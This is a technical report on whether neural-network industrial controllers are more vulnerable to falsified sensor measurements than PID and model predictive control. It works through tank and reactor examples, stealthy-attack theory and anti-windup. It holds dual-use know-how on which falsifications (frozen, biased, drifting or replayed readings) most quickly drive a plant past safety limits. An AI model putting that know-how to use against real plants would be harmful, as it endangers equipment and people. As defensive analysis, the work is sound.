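# Whether learned industrial controllers are more vulnerable to falsified measurements than PID and model predictive control

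## How do PID, model predictive and learned controllers use a measurement?

A feedback controller is a device or program that holds a physical quantity, such as temperature, pressure or level, near a chosen value. It receives measurements from sensors, computes a correction and sends a command to a valve, pump or heater. A large factory can contain thousands of these controllers. Most follow a short formula called PID. Model predictive control (MPC), which uses a mathematical model of the plant to plan ahead, handles some of the harder jobs. Over the past decade, researchers have also worked on learned controllers, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data or in simulation.

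PID, model predictive and learned controllers all act on measurements, so anyone who can falsify the measurements can influence the plant. Whether a learned controller is more vulnerable than the other two depends partly on how each one uses a measurement. A single water tank can show the differences.

### The feedback loop

For example, a controller might have to keep the water level in a tank at two metres, which is the set point. The tank is three metres tall and has a floor area of one square metre. A downstream process draws 10 litres a second from it. The inlet valve admits 20 litres a second when fully open, so at half open the inflow matches the outflow and the level stays constant. Each litre per second of imbalance changes the level by one millimetre a second.

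A sensor sends a measurement of the level to the controller, which turns it into a command for the actuator (here the motorised valve). The level changes, the sensor sends a new value, and the cycle repeats. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) uses separate symbols for the true value of a physical quantity and the value that reaches the controller. This report does the same, with h for the true level and y for the measurement, and also uses r for the set point and u for the valve command. With an uncompromised sensor, y equals h apart from some noise. An attacker can interfere at the sensor, so that y no longer equals h, inside the controller or at the actuator. This report considers only falsified measurements.

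The valve can only move between fully closed and fully open. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) points out that the feedback loop is in effect broken once the valve reaches either limit. The valve then stays there, whatever the level does, until the command comes back within range.

### PID control

A PID controller works from the error, e = r − y. It adds up three terms, which stand for proportional, integral and derivative:

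u(t) = K · [ e(t) + (1/Ti) · ∫ e dt + Td · de/dt ]

Suppose the gain K is 100 percentage points of valve opening per metre of error, the integral time Ti is 500 seconds, the derivative time Td is 30 seconds, and the measurement is 1.8 metres.

The proportional term responds to the present error. An error of 0.2 metres adds 20 percentage points to the valve opening. On its own, this term usually leaves some error, because it falls to zero with the error, but the tank needs a half-open valve even when the level is right.

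The integral term supplies that steady half-opening. It accumulates past error, so if the measurement stayed at 1.8 metres, it would add 4 points after 100 seconds and 20 after 500, as much as the proportional term. If the valve is already at its limit, the accumulated error keeps growing, a fault known as integral windup.

The derivative term responds to the rate of change. If the measured level is rising by a millimetre a second, the error is shrinking at that rate, and the term takes 3 points off the opening to avoid an overshoot. Because it extrapolates the measurement in a straight line, it also amplifies sensor noise, so many engineers leave it out and use a PI controller. Åström and Murray cite a survey of more than 100 boiler-turbine units in Guangdong in which 94.4% of the controllers were PI, 3.7% were full PID and 1.9% were more advanced. They also cite an older survey of over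 eleven thousand controllers in refining, chemicals and paper, where 97% of the regulatory controllers (those that hold a single quantity at its set point) used the PID algorithm.

If the loop settles, so that u and e both stop changing, the integral term ensures that e is zero. At any other constant e, the integral would keep changing, and so would u. Engineers value this property highly because it requires neither a model of the tank nor linear behavior. But e is r minus y, so the property guarantees only that the measurement y reaches the set point. If y is falsified, the true level h may be somewhere else.

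### Model predictive control

An MPC for the same tank might run once a minute, in five steps.

1. Estimate the state. The state is the set of quantities that the model needs in order to predict: here the level and the downstream demand, which has no sensor. Say the model predicted a level of 1.95 metres and the measurement is 1.80. The estimator moves part of the way towards the measurement. With a correction weight of 0.4 the estimate becomes 1.95 + 0.4 · (1.80 − 1.95) = 1.89 metres. If measurements keep landing below the predictions, the estimator also raises its figure for the demand.
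2. Predict. For any planned valve opening u (between 0 and 1) and demand d in litres a second, the model gives the level a minute later as h(k+1) = h(k) + 0.06 · (20·u(k) − d).
3. Optimise within limits. A solver searches for the next ten valve openings that minimise the sum of (h − r)² and w · (change in u)² over the coming ten minutes. The weight w sets the price of moving the valve. The search admits only openings between 0 and 1 and only predicted levels between, say, 0.5 and 2.8 metres.
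4. Apply the first move. If w is zero, the best plan closes the gap of 11 centimetres in one minute by opening the valve to 59%. A larger w spreads the correction over several minutes. Either way the controller sends only the first opening to the valve and discards the rest of the plan.
5. Repeat, a minute later, with a new measurement.

*Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the same cycle in general form, starting from a known state. It warns that sometimes no plan satisfies all the limits, for instance when the starting level is already outside the permitted range, and the solver then returns nothing. Many designers therefore let the solver break a limit on the level but penalize it heavily for doing so. The limits on the valve stay strict because the hardware enforces them anyway.

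In MPC, a measurement affects the valve less directly than in PID. It changes the controller's estimate, which is the starting point for the prediction, the limits and the optimisation. The 2.8-metre ceiling therefore applies to the predicted level, which is only as good as the measurements behind it. However, unlike a plain PID loop, an MPC can compare each measurement with a prediction before acting on it. The difference, 15 centimetres in the example, is the residual.

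### Four kinds of learned controller

"Learned controller" covers several arrangements that differ in what the network outputs and in what stands between that output and the valve.

In the most direct arrangement, the network controls the actuator itself. It takes in the measured level, perhaps with the set point, recent history and readings from other parts of the plant, and outputs a valve opening. Engineers usually train this network, called the policy, by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. For the tank, training would start with a simulator and a network with arbitrary weights. At each step the network outputs an opening, and the simulator returns the next level and a penalty, for example the squared distance from the set point plus an amount for moving the valve. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to lower the expected total penalty, usually counting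 later penalties slightly less. Many current algorithms also train a second network, the critic, to estimate the long-run penalty of taking a given action in a given state. They then adjust the policy's weights to lower the critic's estimate.

Nearly all the computing happens before the learned policy reaches the plant, where it produces each command with one quick pass through the network. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) notes that standard reinforcement learning formulations do not by themselves ensure that the loop is stable or that the controlled quantity settles exactly on its set point. In any PID loop that settles, the integral term ensures that it settles on the set point.

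A network can also learn by imitating an MPC, which lets it compute control moves faster. Solving an optimisation problem every minute is easy for one tank but hard for a large nonlinear process on a small embedded computer. For simple linear problems, engineers can work out the MPC's answer in advance by dividing the possible states into regions, each with its own linear formula, but in the worst case the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of limits. Instead, they run the MPC offline on many states, record the first move it computes for each, and fit a network to the pairs. *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control* (2023) uses the term imitation learning only when the fitted network replaces the original controller without modification. The fit is never perfect, and a small persistent error can leave the level slightly off its set point. Some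 designers add a step to correct this.

In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) set in advance a maximum difference between the neural network's command and that of the MPC it approximates. They design the MPC to tolerate a disturbance of that size and give conditions on the training data under which the network stays within the bound. In a simulated stirred-tank reactor with four state variables, their network reproduced the MPC's behaviour with less computation. The bound compares the two controllers at the same state, so if a falsified measurement supplies the wrong state, both compute their commands from that wrong state.

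A more cautious design leaves the PID loop or the MPC in charge of the valve and has the learned layer adjust its settings, such as K, Ti and Td in a PID controller or the weights in an MPC's objective function. In *Stability-Preserving Automatic Tuning of PID Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the policy outputs the three PID parameters, and the algorithm returns to a baseline set whenever performance during a run becomes too poor. In *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control*, Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues (2024) describe a laboratory version in which reinforcement learning tuned a PI flow controller on a two-tank rig. They found few trials of reinforcement learning on physical equipment, mostly on PID tuning or problems with a handful of variables. The most common test rig was a set of connected tanks.

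In the last arrangement, the learned layer sits above the other controllers and chooses their set points. For the tank, a network might lower the target from 2.0 to 1.6 metres when it predicts a fall in demand, and an ordinary PID loop would then bring the level down. Plants already use layers like this, in which high-level controllers send set points to PID loops that connect directly to the sensors and valves. Bloor and colleagues describe a version in which a learned layer sets an economic schedule and an MPC underneath keeps the process within its limits.

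A controller can belong to more than one of these categories. One design that Bloor and colleagues describe builds the PID formula into the policy network, so the trained network moves the actuator but keeps much of the PID controller's structure.

### Falsified measurements

False data injection means replacing or altering measurements on their way to the controller. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026), a study of falsified pedestrian counts, writes the general case as the honest reading plus an added term that the attacker chooses. Four forms come up again and again. Leaving noise aside, they look like this for the tank:

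| Form | Algebra | What the controller receives |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | y(t) = h(t) + b | Every value 0.3 m too low (b = −0.3) |
| Drift | y(t) = h(t) + c · (t − t₀) | Values that sink another centimetre below the truth each minute |
| Frozen value | y(t) = s | 1.9 m, whatever the water does |
| Replay | y(t) = h(t − τ) | A recording of an earlier, quiet hour |

Bias and drift can be small. *Graph-Native Attention Acceleration for Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) gives the example of a constant 2 °C offset on a temperature measurement. Drift doesn't have to be linear, and *Tureis* (2026), on smart-home sensors, allows any error that keeps growing in one direction. Sensors also drift and stick without an attack, and *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) lists both among the recurring problems of industrial data. Unlike a worn-out sensor, an attacker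 can choose the timing, direction and size of the error.

Replay attacks have the most famous precedent in Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged centrifuges by changing their speed. *Estimating the Impact of Cyber-Attack Strategies for Stochastic Control Systems* (2018) bases its replay model on Stuxnet, with an attacker who records healthy measurements and plays them back to hide tampering with the actuators. Replay can also do harm without actuator tampering, because the controller responds to outdated measurements. When *From Balance to Breach* (2025) replayed old frequency measurements to the controller of a grid battery, the true frequency drifted away from 50 Hz until the replay stopped and the controller corrected it.

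According to *Detecting Generalized Replay Attacks via Time-Varying Dynamic Watermarking* (2019), an attacker can bias or replay measurements without knowing the plant's dynamics, whereas some subtler manipulations require almost complete knowledge of them. Any claim that a controller withstands falsified measurements therefore has to state an attack budget: which sensors the attacker controls, how far and for how long the falsified values can differ from the true ones, and what the attacker knows.

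The budget also depends on the kind of access. Someone who can write to the plant's network, for instance at a gateway, can send the controller any exact value that the system will accept and change several sensor readings in step, all without altering the water itself. Someone who can only disturb a sensor physically has much less control. *AquaSense-ICS* (2026), which presents a dataset for monitoring water quality, describes an experiment in which cigarette smoke, a cup of water and a candle flame were brought close to an environmental sensor. The experiment was meant to imitate pollution and heat, not an attack, but it gives a fair idea of what physical access allows. Smoke sharply lowered the sensor's gas-resistance reading, but it could not have set that reading to a chosen value or changed a humidity reading by a matching amount at the same instant. Some attacks on neural networks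 need that precision, such as gradient-guided perturbations, which change the input in the direction that alters the network's output most.

One intuition about learned controllers is that the type of controller hardly matters, because every controller acts on the number it receives. If the tank's level measurement is 0.3 metres too low, a PID loop will settle with the measurement at 2.0 metres and the water at 2.3. A competent MPC or neural policy will end up in much the same place, because it is also designed to hold the measured level at the set point. *Model-Free Detection and Accommodation of Sensor Faults for a PEM Electrolyzer* (2026) describes the same effect in a device that splits water with electric current, where the measured current converges to the set point but the true current does not, unless the control law allows for a sensor fault. In the battery study, an offset of 0.2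 on the frequency measurement left the grid at 49.8 Hz. Even a simple on-off rule is vulnerable. In a room-sized water treatment testbed, Urbina and colleagues fed a false high pH value to a controller that only switched an acid pump on above 7.05 and off below 6.95. The pump kept running and the water became dangerously acidic.

The other intuition starts from how differently the controllers respond to a small change in a measurement. With the PID settings above, a measurement error of 5 centimetres changes the proportional term by 5 points of valve opening at any tank level, as the formula shows. A neural policy has no such constant, so its response to the same error may be slight at one level and large at another, and may depend on a dozen other inputs. Training shapes the response mainly in the states visited during training runs, and a falsified measurement can create a combination of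 inputs that never occurred in those simulations. Lawrence and colleagues caution that data-driven models may not be valid far outside their training conditions and that deep networks are hard to interpret. An engineer cannot tell from a policy's weights what the valve will do when one of twenty readings is wrong.

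## What does "more vulnerable" mean, and which harms can no controller avoid?

Anyone who calls a neural policy more vulnerable than a PID loop has to say which harm they mean. A falsified measurement can push the plant far from its set point, move it a short distance very quickly, or wear out a valve while barely moving the plant at all. A controller may handle one of these harms well and another badly.

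Some of the harm also has little to do with the type of controller. As in the tank example, any accurate controller passes a constant measurement error on to the plant in full. On some plants, an attacker with enough access and patience can push the true state past any limit, whichever controller is used. A comparison that counts these harms against one kind of controller is unfair.

### Ways to measure the harm

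The most obvious measure of vulnerability is the largest true deviation from the setpoint that a given attack budget allows. For the tank, this might be the furthest the water gets from two metres if an attacker can shift the level measurement by up to 30 centimetres for an hour. Measuring this requires searching for the worst falsification, and a poor search makes a controller look safer than it is.

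Noise complicates the measure because it can push a plant out of its safe range without an attack. *Estimating the Impact of Cyber-Attack Strategies for Stochastic Control Systems* scales each critical quantity so that its safety limit is 1, then proposes two measures. The first is the highest probability, over all critical quantities and time steps, that a quantity is beyond its limit. The second is the expected size of the largest value. For linear plants with Gaussian noise, the paper computes the probability exactly but finds only a lower bound for the expected size.

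How quickly an attack causes harm also matters, because operators and independent safety systems need time to react. With the valve fully open and the usual demand, the tank's level rises by a centimetre a second, so the water takes at least 100 seconds to rise from two metres to the rim, whichever controller is used. *Enhancing Cybersecurity of Chemical Process Control Systems*, a project summary, describes designs that combine MPC with attack detection to guarantee safety for some time after an attack.

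Distance and time don't capture wear. A measurement that jumps up and down can keep a valve moving all day while the water level barely changes. Total valve travel or the number of pump starts would show this damage. Different controllers can also wear out different equipment, as PI control and MPC did in one building study. Cost includes wear as well as wasted energy, lost production and spoiled product. A reactor that runs two degrees too cool may ruin a batch without ever approaching a safety limit.

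Vulnerability can also be measured by the effort an attack takes, including how many sensors the attacker must control, how much they must know about the plant, and how long they must search for a damaging falsification. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (2012) describes earlier work that derived a security metric from the smallest number of sensors an attacker needs for a stealthy attack. Effort is a separate measure from worst-case damage, since a controller's worst case can be severe but very hard to find, or moderate but easy to find.

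Finally, recovery is the time the plant takes to return to normal once the measurements are true again. Integral windup can lengthen it, because the controller has to work off the error it accumulated during the attack.

### How two measures can disagree

Two simple controllers for the tank show how much the choice of vulnerability measure matters. Each sets the valve to half open plus a correction proportional to the measured error. The brisk one adds 100 percentage points of opening per metre of error, and the gentle one adds 10. An attacker makes the measurement read 0.3 metres too low.

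The true level then approaches 2.3 metres exponentially, following h(t) = 2.3 − 0.3 · exp(−t/τ). The time constant τ is 50 seconds for the brisk controller and 500 seconds for the gentle one.

| Measure | Brisk | Gentle |
|---|---|---|
| True level after a two-minute attack | 2.27 m | 2.06 m |
| True level after a very long attack | 2.30 m | 2.30 m |
| Time until the level passes 2.25 m | 1.5 minutes | 15 minutes |
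| Time to return to 2.05 m after a very long attack | 1.5 minutes | 15 minutes |

If 2.25 metres is the safety limit, the gentle controller gives ten times as much warning but takes ten times as long to recover. Its worst deviation is smaller than the other controller's in a two-minute attack and the same in a long one, so that measure doesn't establish which is more vulnerable either.

The gentle controller also holds the level poorly. If the downstream process draws two extra litres a second, the valve has to open by another 10 points. The brisk controller opens it that far once the level is off by 10 centimetres, but the gentle one does so only once it is off by a metre. Any claim about robustness should therefore come with the controller's nominal performance. A learned controller could end up at either extreme, depending partly on how heavily its training penalised valve movement.

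### The shift that accurate control cannot avoid

The tie at 2.30 metres is an instance of a general result. With a constant bias b, the measurement is y = h + b. If the controller brings it to the set point r and holds it there, then

h + b = r, so h = r − b.

The derivation assumes nothing about the controller except that it is accurate. It therefore applies equally to a PI loop, a neural policy that tracks without error, and an offset-free MPC, which corrects for errors in its own model so that the measured quantity settles exactly on its set point.

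The result assumes that the loop settles, the actuator stays within its range and the controller has no other evidence about the true value. A second level sensor that reads correctly could change the outcome, as could an alarm that makes the controller ignore the measurement, but better tracking cannot.

A controller that tracks less accurately passes on less of the bias. Take a heated vessel and let T be its temperature above the surroundings. In the steady state, each percentage point of heater power raises T by G degrees. The controller is a static law, meaning that it has no memory and simply sets the power to u = K · (r − y). With y = T + b, the vessel settles where

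T = GK · (r − T − b), which gives T = GK/(1 + GK) · (r − b).

The bias therefore shifts the temperature by −GKb/(1 + GK). If GK is 4 and the sensor reads 5 degrees too high, the vessel ends up 4 degrees colder than before. A PI loop would have made it 5 degrees colder.

That one degree comes with a large error in normal operation. Without any attack, the static law reaches only four fifths of its set point, so a vessel meant to be 50 degrees above its surroundings is 40 degrees above them. If the sensor then reads 5 degrees too low, the vessel rises to 44 degrees above them, which is closer to the set point than before the attack. If we judged control only by distance from the set point, the falsified measurement would appear to have improved it.

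Engineers can remove the standing error for one set of conditions by adding a constant to the heater power, just as the tank controllers start from a half-open valve. But when conditions change, for instance because the feed gets colder, the static law leaves a fraction 1/(1 + GK) of the disturbance uncorrected. That fraction and the fraction of the bias that reaches the plant always add up to one:

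1/(1 + GK) + GK/(1 + GK) = 1.

With GK at 4, the loop removes 80% of a steady disturbance and copies 80% of a steady sensor bias. With GK at 99, both figures are 99%. A vessel that is too cold and a sensor that reads too low both give the controller a low reading, so it corrects for both in the same way.

Near a given operating point, a neural policy without memory behaves roughly like a static control law, with the slope of its output in place of K. If the trained policy has a steady-state error, a biased measurement may shift the process less than it would under PI control. This smaller shift would be a side effect of poor tracking, but it would look like robustness in a comparison that reported only the shift.

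Even this small advantage requires a finite G, which the tank doesn't have. If the valve opens one point too far, the level keeps rising instead of settling at a new height. It stops only when inflow equals outflow. With both tank controllers, that happens when the measurement is back at two metres, so both pass the whole bias on to the level, although neither has an integral term.

### Plants that let an error grow

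How a plant behaves when nobody corrects it has a large effect on the worst case. Process units fall roughly into three groups:

- Self-regulating units settle by themselves after a small change. Most heated vessels, heat exchangers and mixing tanks do this.
- Integrating units add up any imbalance. Examples are the level in a tank with a pumped outflow and the gas pressure in a vessel with fixed flows in and out.
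- Unstable units move away from their operating point at an increasing rate. Some reactors with heat-producing reactions are unstable, because a small rise in temperature speeds up the reaction and releases more heat than the cooling removes.

A linear model multiplies each natural pattern of movement, or mode, by a factor called its eigenvalue at every time step. A disturbance in that mode fades if the eigenvalue's magnitude is below 1, persists if it is exactly 1, and grows if it is above 1.

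Mo and Sinopoli (2010), in *False data injection attacks in control systems*, linked these modes to what an attacker can achieve. They considered a linear plant with Gaussian noise, a Kalman filter (an estimator that weighs predictions against measurements according to their noise), an optimal linear controller and a failure detector. The attacker falsifies some of the sensors. In essence, the attacker can destabilise the system without alerting the detector if and only if the plant has an unstable mode that only the falsified sensors reveal and that false readings from those sensors can set off. They note on their page for the paper that the published proof of one theorem is wrong but the theorem is correct.

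*The Vulnerability of Cyber-Physical System under Stealthy Attacks* (Sui, Mo and colleagues, 2020) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for vulnerability that includes eigenvalues of exactly 1, so it also covers integrating modes. The controller can use any linear gains that stabilise the loop. The feedback gain, which turns the estimated state into a command, doesn't appear in the condition. The estimator's gain matters only for whether the falsified sensors can set off the mode. Tightening the limit on the residual doesn't change which plants are vulnerable, because the attacker can scale the falsification down.

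The tank shows why an integrating unit is at risk. Suppose the measured level falls another centimetre below the true level each minute. An accurate controller keeps the measurement close to two metres, so the true level rises by a centimetre a minute and the tank overflows after about 100 minutes. Throughout, the valve is less than one percentage point further open than it should be. The data would be the same if the measurements were true and the downstream process drew 10.17 litres a second instead of 10. No controller could distinguish the two cases from these data alone, but adding a flow meter on the outlet would reveal the difference.

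Which sensors the attacker controls can matter more than how many. Sui and colleagues simulate a system in which the control input changes a velocity and the velocity changes a position. A false position measurement lets the estimation error grow without limit while the residual stays within bounds. A false velocity measurement doesn't, because it soon conflicts with the genuine position measurements. When a plant does not meet the vulnerability condition, the damage is at most a constant times the permitted change in the residual. Sui and colleagues computed this bound for a simplified linear model of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant. With one false signal added to two of the model's ten measurements and interference at one of its inputs, the error stayed within the bound.

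Real plants are nonlinear, and so are neural policies. Khazraei and Pajic (2022), in *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks*, extended the result to nonlinear systems, and their longer treatment, *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks* (2023), sets out the conditions in detail. It assumes an attacker who can falsify every sensor and knows the plant model, its current state and the control input. The system is then vulnerable if two things hold:

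1. The closed loop forgets its starting point. Two copies that start in different states and receive the same disturbances converge exponentially.
2. The plant alone does the opposite. For any starting state there is another, arbitrarily close, from which the plant ends up arbitrarily far away under the same inputs.

The proof uses an imaginary second plant that starts in a slightly different state. The attacker reports the imaginary plant's measurements, and the controller steers that plant properly. The attack depends partly on this good control, which makes the effect of the starting state fade. The false measurements therefore soon look like those of a healthy plant, and even the best possible detector does hardly better than guessing. But the real plant receives commands computed for the imaginary one, and because it is unstable, the small initial difference between the two grows without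 limit.

This proof places few restrictions on the controller. The controller can have an internal memory and a nonlinear response, provided its memory doesn't react infinitely sharply to a measurement. The proof would therefore cover an ordinary neural policy that stabilises the loop in the required sense, as well as a conventional nonlinear controller. For linear plants, the attacker doesn't need to know the controller, only how the plant evolves and what its sensors measure.

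However, the theorem makes demanding assumptions about the attacker. In a second version, the attacker can only estimate the plant's state, and the attack becomes easier to detect as the estimate gets worse. The theorem also doesn't cover some plants, including the tank, because a difference between two integrating plants persists but doesn't grow. The linear result of Sui and colleagues applies to the tank instead.

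On self-regulating plants, the controller has more influence over the outcome. Sui and colleagues' finite bound assumes a linear estimator and a linear feedback law, and it can fail for other designs. In *Attack-Resilient State Estimation with Intermittent Data Authentication*, Khazraei and Pajic studied an estimator designed to resist attacks, which takes a short window of measurements at a time and looks for the explanation with the fewest corrupted sensors. An attacker can sometimes make its estimation error arbitrarily large without detection, even when the plant is stable. The true temperature of a self-regulating vessel still cannot exceed what its heater produces at full power, but a controller that relies on such an estimate might heat it to that limit. No comparable general bound covers a neural policy, so finding its worst case on a self-regulating plant requires analyzing or testing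 that particular policy.

### Disruption against detectability in two reactors

Ye and Tang (2025), in *Process Resilience under Optimal Data Injection Attacks*, apply a different measure to a chemical process. They define disruption as how much an attack changes the statistical distribution of the plant's true and estimated states from that of normal operation. Detectability is how much the same attack changes the distribution of the measurements, which indicates how easily a detector could notice it. They measure both changes with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The hypothetical attacker maximises disruption minus a weight times detectability. Varying the weight gives a curve showing how much disruption each sensor allows at each level of detectability.

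The simulated plant consists of two heated stirred tanks in series, each with a concentration sensor and a temperature sensor. A Kalman filter estimates the state, and an optimal linear controller adjusts the feed concentrations and the heating. Falsifying either sensor in the first tank causes more disruption than falsifying either sensor in the second, for the same probability of detection. The two sensors within a tank are almost equally vulnerable. An attacker who misjudges the plant's normal variation causes much less disruption for the same probability of detection. Falsifying more sensors allows more disruption, but the probability of detection rises roughly in proportion to the number falsified.

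The order of the two tanks fits the theory about unstable plants. The published parameters imply that the first tank is unstable at its operating point with constant heating, so a small deviation grows by a factor of e about every 17 minutes. The second tank has twice the total flow, which carries away enough heat to make it stable. But the first tank also feeds the second, so a disturbance in the first affects both, and the simulation doesn't separate these two explanations.

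Ye and Tang compare sensors using a single linear controller on a linearised model, so their curves cannot show whether a PID loop or a neural policy would have fared better on the same reactors. Their measure of disruption counts any change in the distribution, including changes in the estimates alone, so it doesn't measure distance from a safety limit. Under the conditions they analyse, the optimal falsification averages zero, which makes the reactors fluctuate more but doesn't move their average temperature. The measure therefore reveals little about the steady shift that a constant bias causes.

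## How does a PID loop fail when its measurements are false?

If the measurement is off by a constant amount, it still rises when the water does, so a PI controller shifts the level only by the size of the bias. If the measurement is frozen, the controller cannot change the error, so the integral term keeps growing and the valve keeps opening.

### A level measurement frozen 20 centimetres too low

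In this example, a PI loop has a gain K of 100 percentage points of valve opening per metre of error and an integral time Ti of 200 seconds. The tank again has a maximum inflow of 20 litres a second and a constant outflow of 10, but its floor area is now two square metres. The water is at its set point of two metres and the valve is half open when an attacker freezes the measurement at 1.8 metres.

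The error jumps from zero to 0.2 metres and stays there. The proportional term adds 100 · 0.2 = 20 points at once, and the integral term then adds (100/200) · 0.2 = 0.1 points a second. After t seconds the command, in percent, is

u(t) = 50 + 20 + 0.1·t,

which reaches 100 after 300 seconds. Until then, the inflow exceeds the outflow by 4 + 0.02·t litres a second. Dividing by the floor area and adding up over time gives the true level in metres:

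h(t) = 2 + 0.002·t + 0.000005·t².

| Time since the freeze | Valve opening | Measurement | True level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 70% | 1.80 m | 2.00 m |
| 60 s | 76% | 1.80 m | 2.14 m |
| 120 s | 82% | 1.80 m | 2.31 m |
| 180 s | 88% | 1.80 m | 2.52 m |
| 240 s | 94% | 1.80 m | 2.77 m |
| 290 s | 99% | 1.80 m | 3.00 m (overflow) |

After 83 seconds the water rises past 2.2 metres, where a constant bias of the same size would have left it. The tank overflows ten seconds before the valve is fully open. *PLC Memory Attack Detection and Response in a Clean Water Supply System* describes a similar failure on a laboratory water-supply rig built by Robles-Durazno, Moradpoor and colleagues. A false low level reading sent the rig's pump to full speed.

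The tank would still overflow if the measurement froze only one centimetre below the set point, but it would take 30 minutes. The valve would open by one point at first and then by another point every 200 seconds. An error twenty times smaller therefore gives the operators only about six times as long to react.

A measurement frozen at the set point has no effect while demand is constant. The controller sees zero error and keeps the valve half open, so the level stays steady. But if the downstream process then draws one litre a second less, the valve doesn't move, and the water rises by half a millimetre a second and reaches the rim in 33 minutes.

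### What anti-windup changes

Suppose the attacker keeps the measurement at 1.8 metres for an hour. By the end, water has been running over the rim for 55 minutes, and the integral term has grown from 50 points to 410, although the valve is fully open at 100%. When the controller receives the true measurement of 3.0 metres again, the error becomes −1 metre and the proportional term −100 points. The command is therefore 310%, and the valve stays fully open even though the measurement is now correct.

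At this error the integral term shrinks by half a point a second. The command takes 420 seconds to fall to 100% and another 100 seconds to fall to 50%, where inflow matches outflow. The tank therefore overflows for almost nine minutes after the attack has ended. Calerga's *PID Windup*, a teaching module, gives a formula for the range of measurements in which a controller's command stays within the actuator's limits. By that formula, the valve in this loop starts to close when the measured level reaches r + (I − 100)/K, where I is the integral term in points. With I at 410, that level is 5.1 metres, which is above the top of the three-metre tank.

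Windup also happens without an attacker, whenever a controller keeps running but cannot affect what it measures. Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues simulated a PI room-temperature loop that stayed active for eight hours while the heating was off (*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, 2026). After the heating restarted, the room overshot its set point by more than 6 °C and did not recover within the simulated period. With anti-windup, the overshoot was below half a degree.

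Anti-windup has two common forms. One, clamping (also called conditional integration), stops updating the integral term while the valve is at a limit. In the tank, the updates stop after 300 seconds, when the integral term is 80 points and the proportional term supplies the other 20.

Back-calculation lets the integral term keep changing but pulls it back in proportion to the excess command. If v is the raw command and u is the command after limiting it to between 0 and 100%, then

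dI/dt = (K/Ti) · e + (1/Tt) · (u − v).

The tracking time Tt sets how hard the second term pulls. With Tt at 200 seconds, the two terms cancel once the raw command is 20 points above the limit, so the integral term settles at 100. According to IEEE's *Windup*, back-calculation generally recovers more smoothly and clamping is simpler to implement. In this example they perform almost equally well:

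| After an hour at 1.8 m | No anti-windup | Clamping | Back-calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of overflow | 290 s | 290 s | 290 s |
| Water spilled during the attack | 33 m³ | 33 m³ | 33 m³ |
| Raw command when the true measurement returns | 310% | −20% | 0% |
| Water spilled afterwards | 4.7 m³ | none | none |
| Time until the level stays within 10 cm of the set point | 15 minutes | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |

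The first two rows are identical because neither method acts before the valve reaches its limit, and by then the tank is already overflowing. Anti-windup prevents about an eighth of the total spill. If the attack had lasted only three minutes, the valve would never have reached a limit, and all three controllers would have behaved the same.

One variant, a form of conditional integration described by Åström and Murray, acts earlier because it updates the integral only while the error is small. With a threshold of 10 centimetres, the frozen measurement would never add to the integral term, and the valve would stay at 70%. The tank would still overflow, but after 500 seconds instead of 290. The rule would also stop the integral term from correcting large genuine errors, and Åström and Murray use it to illustrate how hard it is to add such rules without careful analysis.

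### Sudden jumps and the derivative term

The derivative term hardly reacts to slow falsification. With a derivative time Td of 30 seconds, it changes the command by half a point when the measurement drifts by a centimetre a minute. If the measurement is frozen, the term contributes nothing after the first moment.

But when a measurement jumps suddenly, an ideal derivative produces an infinitely tall spike, so practical controllers filter the derivative. Åström and Murray give a typical filter time of Td/N, with N between 5 and 20. A jump of size Δ then produces a kick of K·N·Δ that fades over the filter time. If N is 10, the drop from 2.0 to 1.8 metres produces a kick of 200 percentage points with a time constant of three seconds. The command stays above 100% for about six seconds, then falls back towards 70%.

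One such kick adds less than three centimetres of water, but repeated jumps would move the valve far more than under a PI controller.

Some PID controllers apply the derivative only to the measurement, so that a change of set point doesn't cause a spike in the derivative term. This doesn't protect against a false measurement, which still reaches that term.

Engineers can also filter the measurement before all three terms use it. The false drop then arrives gradually instead of all at once, but it still arrives, because the filter passes any steady value, true or false. Within a few filter time constants, the controller receives the full 1.8 metres. Heavier filtering delays the false value for longer, but it also delays the controller's response to real changes in the level.

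Jumps in the measurement can even make anti-windup harmful. Calerga warns that a brief measurement error can reset the integral term if the tracking time is too short, and Åström and Murray give a similar warning about noise. Suppose the tank's PI controller has a tracking time of one second and receives a false reading of zero metres for one second. The proportional term alone contributes 200 points, so the raw command far exceeds the limit and back-calculation lowers the integral term from 50 to below zero. When the true measurement returns, the valve shuts, and the water falls by roughly 30 centimetres before the loop recovers. With a tracking time of 200 seconds, the same false reading moves the level by about half a centimetre.

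### Falsified sensors in a simulated reactor

A plant with several interacting loops is harder to work out by hand. Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues, in *Attacks Against Process Control Systems* (2011), simulated a simplified version of the Tennessee Eastman chemical plant, in which two gases react to form a liquid product. Four PI loops control it:

- One adjusts the main feed to hold the production rate.
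- One adjusts a purge valve, which vents gas, to hold the pressure.
- One adjusts a second feed to hold the share of one reactant in the vented gas.
- One takes over the main feed to control the pressure when the purge valve is at its limit.

The reactor normally runs at 2,700 kilopascals and is considered unsafe above 3,000. The attacker could falsify measurements of pressure, production rate or gas composition, one at a time. Only false pressure measurements pushed the reactor past the limit. This took about 20 hours when the pressure measurement was stuck at its minimum, and about 13 hours in another run, where the false pressure was half the true one. Cárdenas and colleagues describe the extreme values as the most damaging, but in these two runs the extreme value took longer to push the reactor past the limit.

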